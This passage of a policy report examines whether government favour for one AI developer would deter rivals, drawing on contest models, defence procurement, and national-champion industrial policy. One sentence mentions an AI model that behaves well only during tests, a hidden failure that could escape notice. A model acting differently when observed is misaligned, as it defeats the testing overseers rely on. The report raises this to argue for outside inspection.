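Participants responded much more consistently to what their opponent had just done. For a participant who had chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that came before it. But if real developers behave similarly, rivals would pay more attention to how carefully the favoured developer was working than to the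 size of its lead. A backer would then gain more by making that developer's precautions visible and holding it to them than by giving it more chips.

### How followers catch up

A lead in AI is hard to keep because much of what the leader learns reaches its rivals. They can read its published research, hire its staff, train their own models on its models' answers (distillation), or steal the models themselves. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, bringing years of experience building the leading models of the time.

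Suppose a rival works as fast as the leader and also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying. If it starts 12 months behind, it will be less than 6 months behind after 7 months and about 3 months behind after a year. To keep its 12-month lead, the leader would have to advance more than twice as fast as the rival does on its own. These numbers are invented, but steady copying at any rate would shrink the lead. The leader therefore can't take its time and keep its lead unless its backer keeps adding to the help.

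Leaks can also keep a follower in the race. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, both players gained an extra unit of knowledge in any round in which they both invested. Players who got this bonus invested significantly more in the next round, even though it was the same for both and so didn't directly shrink the gap. In AI, a follower probably has more to learn from the leader than the reverse, which should give it a stronger reason to continue.

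The favoured developer could limit leaks by keeping its best models to itself, so that rivals could not train on those models' answers. But it would lose the income from selling them, and outsiders could not easily tell how far ahead it was, so its lead might not discourage rivals.

AI that helps with AI research could help the leader. A better model would speed up work on the next one, much as experience raises a firm's chance of a discovery in the patent race, and the lead would compound. But a lead can grow in capability without growing in months. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and progress doubles from 1 unit a month to 2. Once both are moving at the new speed, the gap in capability has grown from 6 units to 12, but if the leader pauses, the rival still needs only six months to close it.

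Faster progress would therefore make a given lead look bigger without giving the developer any more time for safety work. The lead in months grows only if the leader gets a benefit from its own AI that the rival doesn't get on reaching the same point. That could happen if the leader also had far more compute to run its AI researchers. A head start in compute might then become a lasting advantage, which would discourage rivals and make the favoured developer harder to control.

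A leader that slows down has to expect its rivals to slow down too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for it.

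In their model, the danger remains while the leader waits, because its existing system is still ahead of the safety research. If the follower catches up before the safety research does, both companies pause unless they are too far beyond the safe level, in which case they race. A favoured developer could therefore use up its whole lead on a pause and end up back in a close race, with more powerful systems than before.

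### A lead that creates new competitors

A strong leader can also bring new companies into the race. Most of these models rule this out by fixing the number of players. OpenAI is the clearest example. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, then the most prominent company trying to build AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI launched that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

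OpenAI's founders' emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, show that Google's lead alarmed them but did not deter them. In February 2016, Musk urged his co-founders to offer researchers more money because he thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. The founders wanted to keep a particular competitor from winning, a motive called enmity in the contest models, and a larger lead for that competitor gave them more reason to act. A firm in a patent race would instead weigh its likely profit against the cost of research.

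One case can't show how often this happens, and Google had earned its position without being officially chosen. Some people might accept a leader with a good safety record more readily than they accepted Google. But official favour could just as easily increase the resentment. If the government announced that one company should lead AI development, investors and researchers who distrusted that company would know which rival they had to beat. New entrants are also easier to deter now than in 2015, because scarce and expensive compute is a bigger obstacle.

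### Rivals in other countries

A domestic head start is least likely to discourage foreign developers, because many of the tools for creating it apply only within the country. The US government can decline to buy from an American company or refuse it a licence, but it can't do the same to a Chinese company in China.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety equals its lead over the next developer when enmity is 1. Suppose that the favoured developer has a capability of 0.8, a domestic rival 0.7 and a foreign rival 0.6. The favoured developer leads by 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If the government bars the domestic rival from competing, the lead rises to 0.2 and the chance of disaster falls to 80 percent. Further restrictions on domestic companies can't increase the lead, because the foreign developer is now in second place. Extra compute would increase the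 lead over both rivals, but only if the foreign government did not respond by giving its own developer more.

Backing from a foreign government can also remove a rival's reason for giving up. In the patent race, the follower quits because it expects to lose money, but a state-backed company may not mind losing money. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the tiny lead is decisive only because neither firm can commit to continuing whatever happens. If the follower could credibly make that commitment, the leader might withdraw instead. A national AI programme, with public money and political prestige invested in it, comes much closer to such a commitment than a company's research budget does.

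Governments are also more likely than companies to see each other as enemies, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a capable laggard cuts corners when competitors see each other that way. Discouraging domestic rivals could even add to the danger if it left two countries' national favourites competing with each other, because each government might then see the other's company as an arm of the state.

A lead over a foreign rival may be more useful for bargaining. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping to it. But when the rewards for being first are high, whether the two countries can avoid a race depends on the size of the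 gap between them. A government that widens its lead could therefore change whether a deal is possible.

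## What happened when defence buyers favoured one supplier?

Governments favoured certain suppliers of advanced technology long before the race to build AI. Defence and space agencies offer some of the best evidence, because auditors examine their spending and their programmes run for decades. Several times, an early contract gave one company an advantage that lasted many years, and the buyer later spent billions of dollars bringing in a competitor.

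### Why early contracts give a lasting advantage

Companies get better at building complicated machines with practice. Suppose a company's cost per engine falls by a fifth each time it doubles the total number of engines it has built.

| Engines built so far | Cost of the latest engine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 16 | 41 |

A company that has built eight engines can make the next one for about 50, while a newcomer's first engine would cost 100. The experienced company can therefore charge almost 100 and keep the difference.

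The existing supplier also owns the specialised tools and test stands, and its staff already have security clearances. The buyer has trained mechanics and stocked spare parts for one design, and would have to do both again for another. Cioaca (2025) observes that US government research contracts often carry an implicit promise of production contracts later, so a small early award can help decide who gets the large ones.

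The usual remedy is a second source, another supplier kept in business so that the buyer does not depend on the first. If the buyer gives a newcomer enough drawings and training to build its first engine for 64 instead of 100, the experienced company has to bid less than 64 to keep the work. The buyer then saves money even if the newcomer never wins an order. But dividing the work leaves each company with less experience. One company that builds all sixteen engines gets its cost down to 41, while two companies that build eight each only get to 51.

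*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that buys the first batch from the developer and then makes it bid against a second source for the rest. Only the developer knows its true costs, so it is tempted to exaggerate them. Under the contracts that cost the government least, a developer that reports high costs loses the rest of the production. The government can credibly threaten this because it could buy a more expensive alternative system. The backer of an AI developer would need a similar alternative, perhaps an older or weaker model that it could manage with.

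Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *Repeated auctions of incentive contracts, investment, and bidding parity*, studied whether the buyer should favour the existing supplier when the contract comes up again. One reason to do so is that a supplier will invest less if it expects a successor to inherit its improvements. They concluded that the gains from a second supplier are smaller than one might hope.

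This problem could be serious for AI safety research, because the research is easy to copy and a responsible buyer would want every developer to use it. A favoured developer that expected the buyer to share its methods with rivals would have less reason to pay for the research, so the buyer might have to fund it directly.

Two suppliers may also quietly stop competing. If each is sure of a third of the orders whatever it bids, neither has much reason to bid low. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* sets out to test a theory suggesting that splitting production strongly encourages collusion, unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs. That uncertainty is more likely early in the production of a sophisticated technology, and AI may remain at that stage for some time.

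### Two makers of fighter engines, then one

By early 1984, Pratt & Whitney had delivered more than 3,000 fighter engines, worth over $10 billion, to the US military. The Air Force was unhappy with the company's costs and its slow response to safety concerns, which mattered most for the single-engine F-16, so it had paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In February 1984, the Air Force split the next year's order, buying 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney.

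Pratt & Whitney nearly got none of the order, because its proposal raised the price steeply for anything less than all of it. The Air Force gave it a share to preserve competition. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), an audit for Congress, found that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force expected to make up for the extra cost through lower bids in later years, more responsive suppliers and protection against a stoppage at one factory.

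The gamble seems to have worked. Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress that total costs in the first four years were about 21 percent below the programme's baseline estimate, with savings of nearly 30 percent on buying the engines and 16 percent on operating them. Part of the saving may only mean that the baseline estimate was too high.

Between 1985 and 1990, General Electric and its competitor split the orders, with one winning 51 percent and the other 49 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. General Electric had caught up from 3,000 engines behind, but it needed a buyer willing to pay to develop its engine and then to divide orders between two suppliers.

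Competition worked less well when it covered only part of a programme. The Navy once hired Pratt & Whitney to build a General Electric engine from General Electric's drawings. Officials told Sullivan's team that the suppliers became somewhat more responsive, but the arrangement was not ideal because nobody was competing to design a better engine.

Congress wanted a similar rivalry for the F-35, the fighter that was to replace much of the US fleet. From 1996 it required a second engine, which General Electric developed with Rolls-Royce to be interchangeable with Pratt & Whitney's. Two administrations tried to cancel the second engine, starting with the 2007 budget, but Congress kept restoring the money until 2011. The Pentagon ended the engine programme that April, and the two companies stopped work in December. The engine never entered service, although Congress had provided about $2.5 billion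 for it by 2009.

Sullivan had estimated what it would take for the second engine to pay for itself. With Pratt & Whitney as the only supplier, the remaining cost of the engines was $53.4 billion.

| How the orders are divided | Extra cost of a second engine | Saving needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | $3.6 billion | 10.3% |
| 50/50 | $4.5 billion | 12.3% |

An equal split costs more because neither company gets as much practice. The required saving is more than 8.4 percent ($4.5 billion divided by $53.4 billion) because the buyer pays the extra cost early but gets much of the saving decades later, and because Sullivan assumed no savings during development or the first five production batches.

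He thought it was reasonable to expect savings of this size, given the experience of the 1980s. But the Pentagon and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises it, concluded that competition would not repay the investment. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, argued that most of the market was not really open, because European partners would probably choose the engine with European parts, and the Navy and Marines would accept only one type since ships have little room for spares.

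The case was also unusual because each company had its own design, whereas a second source typically builds the same design as the first, as Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues explain in *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*. AI developers would offer different designs too, so a government that wanted two of them would have to pay to develop both unless the market covered the cost.

Pratt & Whitney's later record does not conclusively support either side. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), reported that the company delivered 235 of 237 engines late over three production periods but still earned between 37 and 78 percent of the fees meant to reward on-time delivery. The aircraft also arrived late, however, and nobody knows whether a second engine maker would have done better.

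In 2023, twelve years after the cancellation, the Air Force decided against fitting the F-35 with a new type of engine, partly because it would have cost $6.7 billion and would not have fitted every version of the aircraft. It chose to upgrade the existing engine instead, so the original supplier, Pratt & Whitney, kept its secure position.

### A rocket monopoly and its challenger

A buyer can also end up with one supplier without choosing a favourite. The US military's satellite launch programme began in 1995 and aimed to cut launch costs by at least 25 percent, according to *GAO Skewers United Launch Alliance Contract Plans* by Citizens Against Government Waste. The government picked two rockets, one from Boeing and one from Lockheed Martin, and expected commercial customers to help keep both companies in business. But GAO reported in 2004 that the commercial market had never materialised.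 The next year, the companies announced that they would combine their launch businesses as United Launch Alliance (ULA).

ULA was the programme's only supplier from 2006 to 2013. It was reliable. Senator Richard Shelby, whose state of Alabama has ULA's main factory, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014 that it had completed 68 successful missions in a row. It was also expensive. GAO estimated that the programme's cost per unit had risen by 222 percent over two decades, adjusted for inflation, SpaceNews reported. The programme was on course to cost about $70 billion through 2030, but GAO said the Pentagon knew little about why launches cost what they did.

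In December 2013, the Pentagon committed to buying 35 more rocket cores from ULA over five years. According to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2014), that left up to 14 launches for any newcomers the Air Force certified. SpaceX sued over the ULA purchase in April 2014, settled in January 2015 and received certification that May.

In April 2016 SpaceX won its first contest under the new arrangements, for an $82.7 million contract to launch a navigation satellite. ULA did not bid, but the Air Force said SpaceX's price was about 40 percent below ULA's pricing.

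SpaceX had survived the years of ULA's monopoly because it had other customers. In December 2008, when SpaceX was nearly out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. A government that favours one company through one agency may therefore keep that company's rival in business through another.

By April 2025 SpaceX was a larger supplier than ULA. The Space Force awarded 54 missions that month, giving 28 to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and seven to Blue Origin. By dividing the missions, it kept SpaceX from replacing ULA as the monopoly supplier.

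Competition had a drawback that is relevant to AI safety. Under ULA's old contract, the government reimbursed the company's costs and could inspect its cost and performance data. In 2015, GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* warned that the Air Force's new way of buying launches would change its access to this information. Similarly, a government may find it easier to demand to see how an AI developer tests its models if it supports the developer heavily than if it buys a finished service at a fixed price.

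### The capsule that cost less and flew first

In September 2014, NASA chose two companies to fly astronauts to the space station so that it would no longer need Russian rockets. It awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion. Both companies had to finish a capsule, fly a test with astronauts and then carry out up to six missions.

NASA's evaluators had rated Boeing's proposal higher on technical approach and past performance, so NASA might well have chosen Boeing if it had had money for only one capsule. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020, about three years later than NASA had originally hoped. Boeing carried its first in June 2024. Both contracts had fixed prices, so Boeing had to absorb roughly $2 billion in losses.

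Even a fixed price did not fully protect NASA from paying more. NASA's inspector general reported in November 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287 million, partly to keep the company committed to the programme and avoid a gap in flights. The inspector general considered $187 million of this unnecessary. NASA had not given SpaceX a chance to propose a solution to the same gap.

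Having a second supplier also made it easier for NASA to be careful. Boeing's capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks on its way to the station in 2024. NASA decided to bring it home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Without another American capsule, NASA would have had more reason to accept the risk of using Boeing's. A government that depended on one AI developer would likewise have more reason to keep using that developer's latest model if it turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

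### Does a protected supplier stay careful?

Supporters of a head start expect the favoured developer to take more care because its position is secure. Emergent BioSolutions is a useful test because it sold a safety product and had no American competitor. Its predecessor, BioPort, bought the only licensed US anthrax-vaccine factory from the state of Michigan in 1998. A year later, the Pentagon rescued the company by more than doubling the price it paid per dose, while regulators still would not let BioPort ship vaccine from its renovated plant.

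The government did try to find another supplier. In 2004 it signed an $877.5 million contract with VaxGen for a newer vaccine, but it cancelled the contract two years later when VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial. Emergent bought VaxGen's vaccine in 2008. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half of the national emergency stockpile's annual budget on Emergent's anthrax vaccines.

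Officials also chose Emergent's Baltimore factory as a reserve for making vaccines in a pandemic. In 2020 they gave the company a $628 million order, largely to set aside production space for COVID-19 vaccines. Early in 2021, the factory contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which Emergent was making at the same site. The batch would have supplied up to 15 million doses. Johnson & Johnson found the error in its own tests before anyone received any of the doses.

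Government inspectors then found dirty conditions and poorly trained staff. The government ended the contract in November 2021. A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that Emergent had known about serious quality problems, hidden some of them from inspectors, and been forced to destroy almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

The case shows that a protected supplier of a safety product can become careless, but it doesn't prove that protection was the cause. The company was rushing to make two similar vaccines in one factory during a pandemic, and the failure didn't involve the anthrax vaccine, on which it had a monopoly. Still, after years of secure government income, the factory wasn't ready for the emergency it was meant to handle.

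ULA had a similar monopoly and a far better safety record. One likely reason is that a failed launch is obvious within minutes, whereas poor work in a reserve factory can go unnoticed until somebody needs the product. The military also checked ULA's rockets closely and paid heavily for reliability, while much of Emergent's pandemic money was for keeping factory space available. Some AI failures would be as obvious as a failed launch, but others, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, could stay hidden for a long time. A backer worried about hidden failures would have to pay for outside inspection instead of trusting the developer's record.

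### How submarines shaped nuclear power

Favouring a supplier can also mean favouring its technology. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) studied why most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. He reports that experts considered this design inferior to others. He attributes its success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines.

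The US Navy needed a dependable reactor that would fit inside a submarine. It launched its first nuclear submarine in 1954, and the team behind it then oversaw the first large American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957 and also used a light-water reactor. Builders learned something from each light-water reactor that made the next one cheaper and less risky. By the time other designs were ready for sale, light-water reactors were well established.

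Westinghouse and General Electric competed to sell reactors throughout this period, but both sold light-water designs. Their competition protected customers from a monopoly but did not keep other reactor technologies competitive. A government that supported two AI developers using the same training methods might likewise have a choice of companies but no real choice of approach to safety.

Some engineers would dispute that a better reactor lost. Britain's gas-cooled reactors suffered long delays, and reactors cooled with liquid sodium had leaks and fires, so light water may have won partly on merit. But the Navy had chosen light water to suit submarines. If a defence ministry gave one AI developer a long lead, the methods that became standard might reflect military needs more than the safety of civilian users.

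### Do awards discourage other companies' research?

Most of the evidence suggests that defence spending increases private research, although it should sometimes reduce it if favouring one company discouraged the others. Lichtenberg (1988) reported in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* that companies put 9.3 cents of each extra dollar of government sales into their own research, compared with 1.7 cents of each extra dollar of other sales.

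The government paid for part of this supposedly private research. The Pentagon let contractors add some of the cost of their own research to the price of their contracts, up to a ceiling that they negotiated each year. Nearly all of them spent more than their ceiling. They couldn't recover the excess that year, but spending more could help them negotiate a higher ceiling later.

Lichtenberg measured this effect with data on about 275 contractors in 1985 and 1986. In the long run, spending 1 percent more raised the ceiling by 0.75 percent. The ceilings added up to 71 percent of what the companies spent, and the Pentagon paid only its share of their sales, which was 69.5 percent. Its contribution to an extra dollar of research was therefore

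0.75 × 0.71 × 0.695 = 0.37

or 37 cents. If we subtract that from the 9.3 cents, companies were still putting about 6 cents of their own money into research for every extra dollar of government sales. The arrangement also favoured established suppliers, because a company with no military sales got nothing back.

Lichtenberg attributes the remaining effort to the Pentagon's design competitions, in which the prize was a large contract. In contest terms, an open competition raises the value of winning, whereas an award without competition gives the recipient a head start. He had found in an earlier article in the *American Economic Review* that competitive contracts drew in private research, while research contracts awarded without competition tended to replace it. That matches the prediction that a head start partly substitutes for the recipient's own effort.

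*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments may fund research in industries that are already promising, where companies would have spent more anyway. To isolate the effect of government funding, the study used changes in each industry's predicted defence research funding. Military budgets depend heavily on wars and politics, so these changes are less likely to reflect an industry's commercial prospects.

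On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research. Moretti and colleagues also found that government funding for an industry in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. This should worry a backer who hoped that supporting a domestic AI developer would calm foreign ones, although the increase could come from companies learning from new discoveries as well as from racing to keep up.

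These studies do not separate out the companies that lost. An industry's total research could rise even if a losing rival did less, because the favoured company and its suppliers did much more. But if public awards usually made rivals give up, private research across an industry would probably not grow this much. A large AI contract would therefore probably increase the industry's total research, particularly if other companies think they could win the next one.

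### Why AI developers depend less on government

Government orders matter much less to AI developers than to makers of fighter engines. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue was then about $10 billion a year, so losing the whole contract would have cost it roughly 2 percent of one year's revenue. A frontier AI developer can keep competing without any defence work, whereas General Electric needed Air Force money to enter the F-16 contest.

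A contract is therefore a weak way to put one AI developer ahead, unless it comes with a lot of compute or a legal privilege. Commercial demand also reduces the need for defence buyers to pay for a second supplier. The launch programme lost its competition when the expected private customers did not appear, whereas several AI developers already have hundreds of millions of users or large business customers.

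Some of a first supplier's advantages in defence also apply to AI. An AI company learns from how its customers use its models, and a military customer may build its software and procedures around one model. Replacing that model on an ordinary network might take weeks or months, far less than the fifteen years that Congress and the Pentagon spent on the F-35's second engine. It would take longer on classified networks, where a new supplier needs cleared staff and approval for its software. Early contracts for classified work are therefore the most likely to create a lasting favourite.

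An AI developer with so little government income could refuse the government's safety conditions, or accept them only for the version it sells to the government. A government with several suppliers can more easily drop one that refuses, but it can also drop one for being too cautious. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this is a real possibility.

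## What happened when governments backed national champions?

A national champion is a company that a government favours so that it will beat foreign rivals, whether or not the government buys anything from it. Governments have chosen champions in aircraft, computers, ships and now AI. Their support has often made the favoured company or industry larger, but the strongest foreign rivals have rarely backed down, and those rivals' governments have tended to intervene.

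### How a subsidy could make a foreign rival retreat

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1985) explains how a country could gain by subsidising one company. It considers two companies from different countries that sell the same product in a third. An export subsidy ordinarily benefits foreign customers at the subsidising country's expense. But if only two companies share a profitable market, the unsubsidised one expects its competitor to sell more, so it produces less and loses part of the profit to that competitor. Of the arguments for industrial policy, this is the closest to the argument that a head start would discourage rivals.

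*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates the idea with invented numbers for Boeing and Airbus. Each company decides whether to build a new airliner, and the market has room for only one. The table shows their profits with no subsidy, with a European subsidy of 10 for building, and with both that and an American subsidy of 10.

| Who builds | No subsidy | Europe subsidises Airbus | Both governments subsidise |
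|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing −5, Airbus +5 | Boeing +5, Airbus +5 |
| Only Boeing | Boeing +100, Airbus 0 | Boeing +100, Airbus 0 | Boeing +110, Airbus 0 |
| Only Airbus | Boeing 0, Airbus +100 | Boeing 0, Airbus +110 | Boeing 0, Airbus +110 |

Without a subsidy, whichever company commits first gets the market. If Europe pays Airbus 10, Airbus makes money by building whether or not Boeing builds too. Boeing knows this and stays out, so a subsidy of 10 brings Airbus a profit of 110.

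The last column shows what happens if the United States responds. Each company now makes money by building, regardless of what the other does, so neither retreats. Each earns 5 and each government has paid 10, which leaves both countries worse off by 5. The result is even worse for someone who wanted a calmer race, because two companies are now certain to build.

The plan can also fail without a second subsidy. If Boeing's costs were a little lower than Europe believed, so that it would earn 5 even with Airbus in the market, it would build anyway. The argument assumes the market can't support both companies, and AI looks different. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each part of the AI supply chain with an index that antitrust agencies use, on which a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal companies score 5,000. The use of frontier models scored about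 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal companies, so a subsidy that drove one out would still leave many others.

In Brander and Spencer's model, companies choose how much to produce, and the results should concern a backer who wants less activity. The results below assume that the first unit sells for 12 more than it costs to make, that each further unit lowers the price by 1, and that each government that subsidises chooses the per-unit subsidy that is best for its own country.

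| Who subsidises | Home company's output | Foreign company's output | Total output | Home country's net gain | Foreign country's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Home government (3 per unit) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Both governments (2.4 per unit) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

In the second row, the subsidised company raises output by 2 units while the foreign company cuts output by only 1, so this kind of subsidy increases total production as well as shifting it to the favoured company. In the third row, both countries are worse off, but neither government would stop subsidising on its own because its net gain would fall from 11.5 to 10.2.

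Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly*, showed that the advice to subsidise can reverse. If the companies compete by setting prices, the foreign one answers a subsidised price cut with a cut of its own, and the home country usually does better by taxing its exporter. AI developers commit to data centres years ahead, which resembles choosing output, and then undercut each other's prices, so it isn't obvious which economic model a backer should rely on.

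### What Boeing did

Airbus began in 1970 as a European partnership. Governments covered much of the cost of developing its new aircraft with loans that it could repay from sales. Its first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974, and Boeing launched a competing aircraft, the 767, in 1978.

*Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) simulated the market with and without the Airbus A300. Airlines gained from lower prices, and Boeing lost profits it would have made without the A300. It was much less clear whether Europe gained after paying for the subsidies. The simulation relied on rough estimates of costs that neither company published, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

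In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2004) estimated how airlines choose between wide-body aircraft and used this to study a 1992 agreement in which the United States and Europe limited their support for aircraft makers. Prices rose by about 3 percent afterwards, which is what one would expect if the cuts in support had raised the companies' costs by 5 percent. Limiting support on both sides therefore reduced competition slightly, which two decades of support for one side had not done.

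The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization about subsidies to Airbus. Europe complained about subsidies to Boeing, and the organisation eventually found that both companies had received illegal subsidies. The two sides put tariffs on each other's goods, then suspended them in 2021. This outcome roughly matches the last column of Krugman's table.

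Some of Airbus's competitors did leave the market. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Both were weaker than Boeing, and Airbus was only one of their problems. If AI followed the same pattern, government support for one developer might drive out weaker rivals but leave the strongest in place, and the strongest might hire the engineers of those that left.

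Boeing's later history also bears on whether rivals under pressure cut corners. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient version of the Airbus A320, and it decided to update its old 737 quickly instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the updated planes, the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the new Airbus had contributed to Boeing's mistakes. Airbus was established by then and would have been a formidable competitor even without new subsidies, so the crashes are evidence about close races more than about government help, though they also show that a rival can respond to a champion's success by taking risks with other people's lives.

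### A computer champion that France could not drop

France had less success with computers. In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker. The United States was also blocking the sale of powerful computers for France's nuclear weapons programme. The government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which created a new company, CII, to give France its own computer industry. CII merged with Bull in 1976, and the state nationalised the merged company in 1982.

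IBM did not retreat when France gave Bull public money and favoured French machines in government offices. IBM sold worldwide and could spread its research costs over far more customers, while Bull depended heavily on France. Bull lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990 and kept losing money. In 1993 and 1994 the state put in another 11.1 billion francs, which the European Commission allowed on the understanding that France would privatise the company.

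The French technology company Atos bought Bull in 2014 and later ran into financial trouble. In 2025 the French state agreed to buy Atos's advanced computing business, which descends largely from Bull, for up to €410 million. France had a serious reason, since these machines run the simulations behind its nuclear weapons. A champion can fail against its rivals and still be too useful for the government to abandon. The same could happen with a favoured AI developer whose models were used in defence and public services, even if it was no longer the most careful developer.

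### Better evidence from Korea and China

Airbus and Bull are only two cases, so they can't show how such policies usually turn out. Economists have found stronger evidence in two large programmes in Asia, which they studied using data on whole industries.

In 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a drive to build up heavy and chemical industries, including steel, ships, machinery and electronics. State-controlled banks gave them cheap loans. The drive ended abruptly after Park's assassination in 1979. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) uses the policy's sudden start and end to compare the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing. It finds that the targeted industries grew much faster during the drive and kept their advantage after it ended. Manufacturers that bought their products benefited too. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1973, which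 suggests that the government didn't just pick industries that were about to grow anyway.

Choi and Levchenko (2021) compared individual companies in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*. Thirty years after the subsidies stopped, the companies that had received them were still larger than those that had not. That was a good result for a government that wanted big exporters. For the backer of an AI developer, it is both a benefit and a risk, because a successful head start may last even after the backer decides to end it.

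Korea backed several companies in the same industry. Hyundai, Daewoo and Samsung all built ships, for example. The government also watched exports closely when deciding which companies should get more loans. A company can't easily fake sales to demanding foreign customers, so exports gave officials an easy way to check whether their money was working, while backers of AI safety have no measure nearly as good.

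China tried something similar with shipbuilding, which it made a strategic industry in 2006. The government did not publish the size of its support, so *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimated it from the shipyards' behaviour. The study attributed to subsidies any building, expansion or opening of shipyards beyond what costs and market conditions could explain. It put total support at about $91 billion between 2006 and 2013.

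China's subsidies raised its share of the world shipbuilding market by more than 40 percent, mostly at the expense of shipyards in other countries. In that sense, foreign rivals retreated, much as Brander and Spencer predicted. But each dollar of subsidy added only about 18 cents to the profits of Chinese shipbuilders. Payments that encouraged new companies to enter were the most wasteful, because they attracted many small, inefficient yards that stood idle when demand fell. Support aimed at the more productive shipyards would have wasted less.

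*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015), which covered all medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, found that subsidies did more for productivity in industries where companies already competed hard. They also did more when the government spread them across many companies instead of concentrating them on a few. The paper argues that companies prefer to avoid each other by making different products, but that support for a whole industry draws several of them into it, and each then has to innovate to stay ahead of the rest.

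The two studies are compatible. Barwick and colleagues found that money spent on attracting weak newcomers was wasted, and Aghion and colleagues found that established companies made better use of help if their competitors received it too. On this evidence, a government that wants growth should help several capable companies and keep them competing.

Spreading support across companies worked by sharpening competition, so a backer who wants a calmer AI race has to draw the opposite lesson from this evidence. Concentrating support produced less innovation, perhaps because a secure company had less reason to try. But a company that improves its products more slowly may have become slack rather than put the spare effort into safety, and none of these studies measured safety.

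### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea is now applying its old method to AI. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to build a national AI model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). It chose five teams, gave them chips, and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

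Lee (2026) described the first two rounds in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. In January 2026 the government dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and later admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it dropped Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The three teams will share about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of the year, up from around 768 in the first.

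Motif's elimination shows how much a backer's choice depends on the scoring. On an international index of model performance, Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry's own formula gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' assessments. After Motif objected, the ministry published the totals, which 이 (2026), in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column asking whether the objection was justified, sets out:

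| Team | Score on the international index | Total in the ministry's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 |

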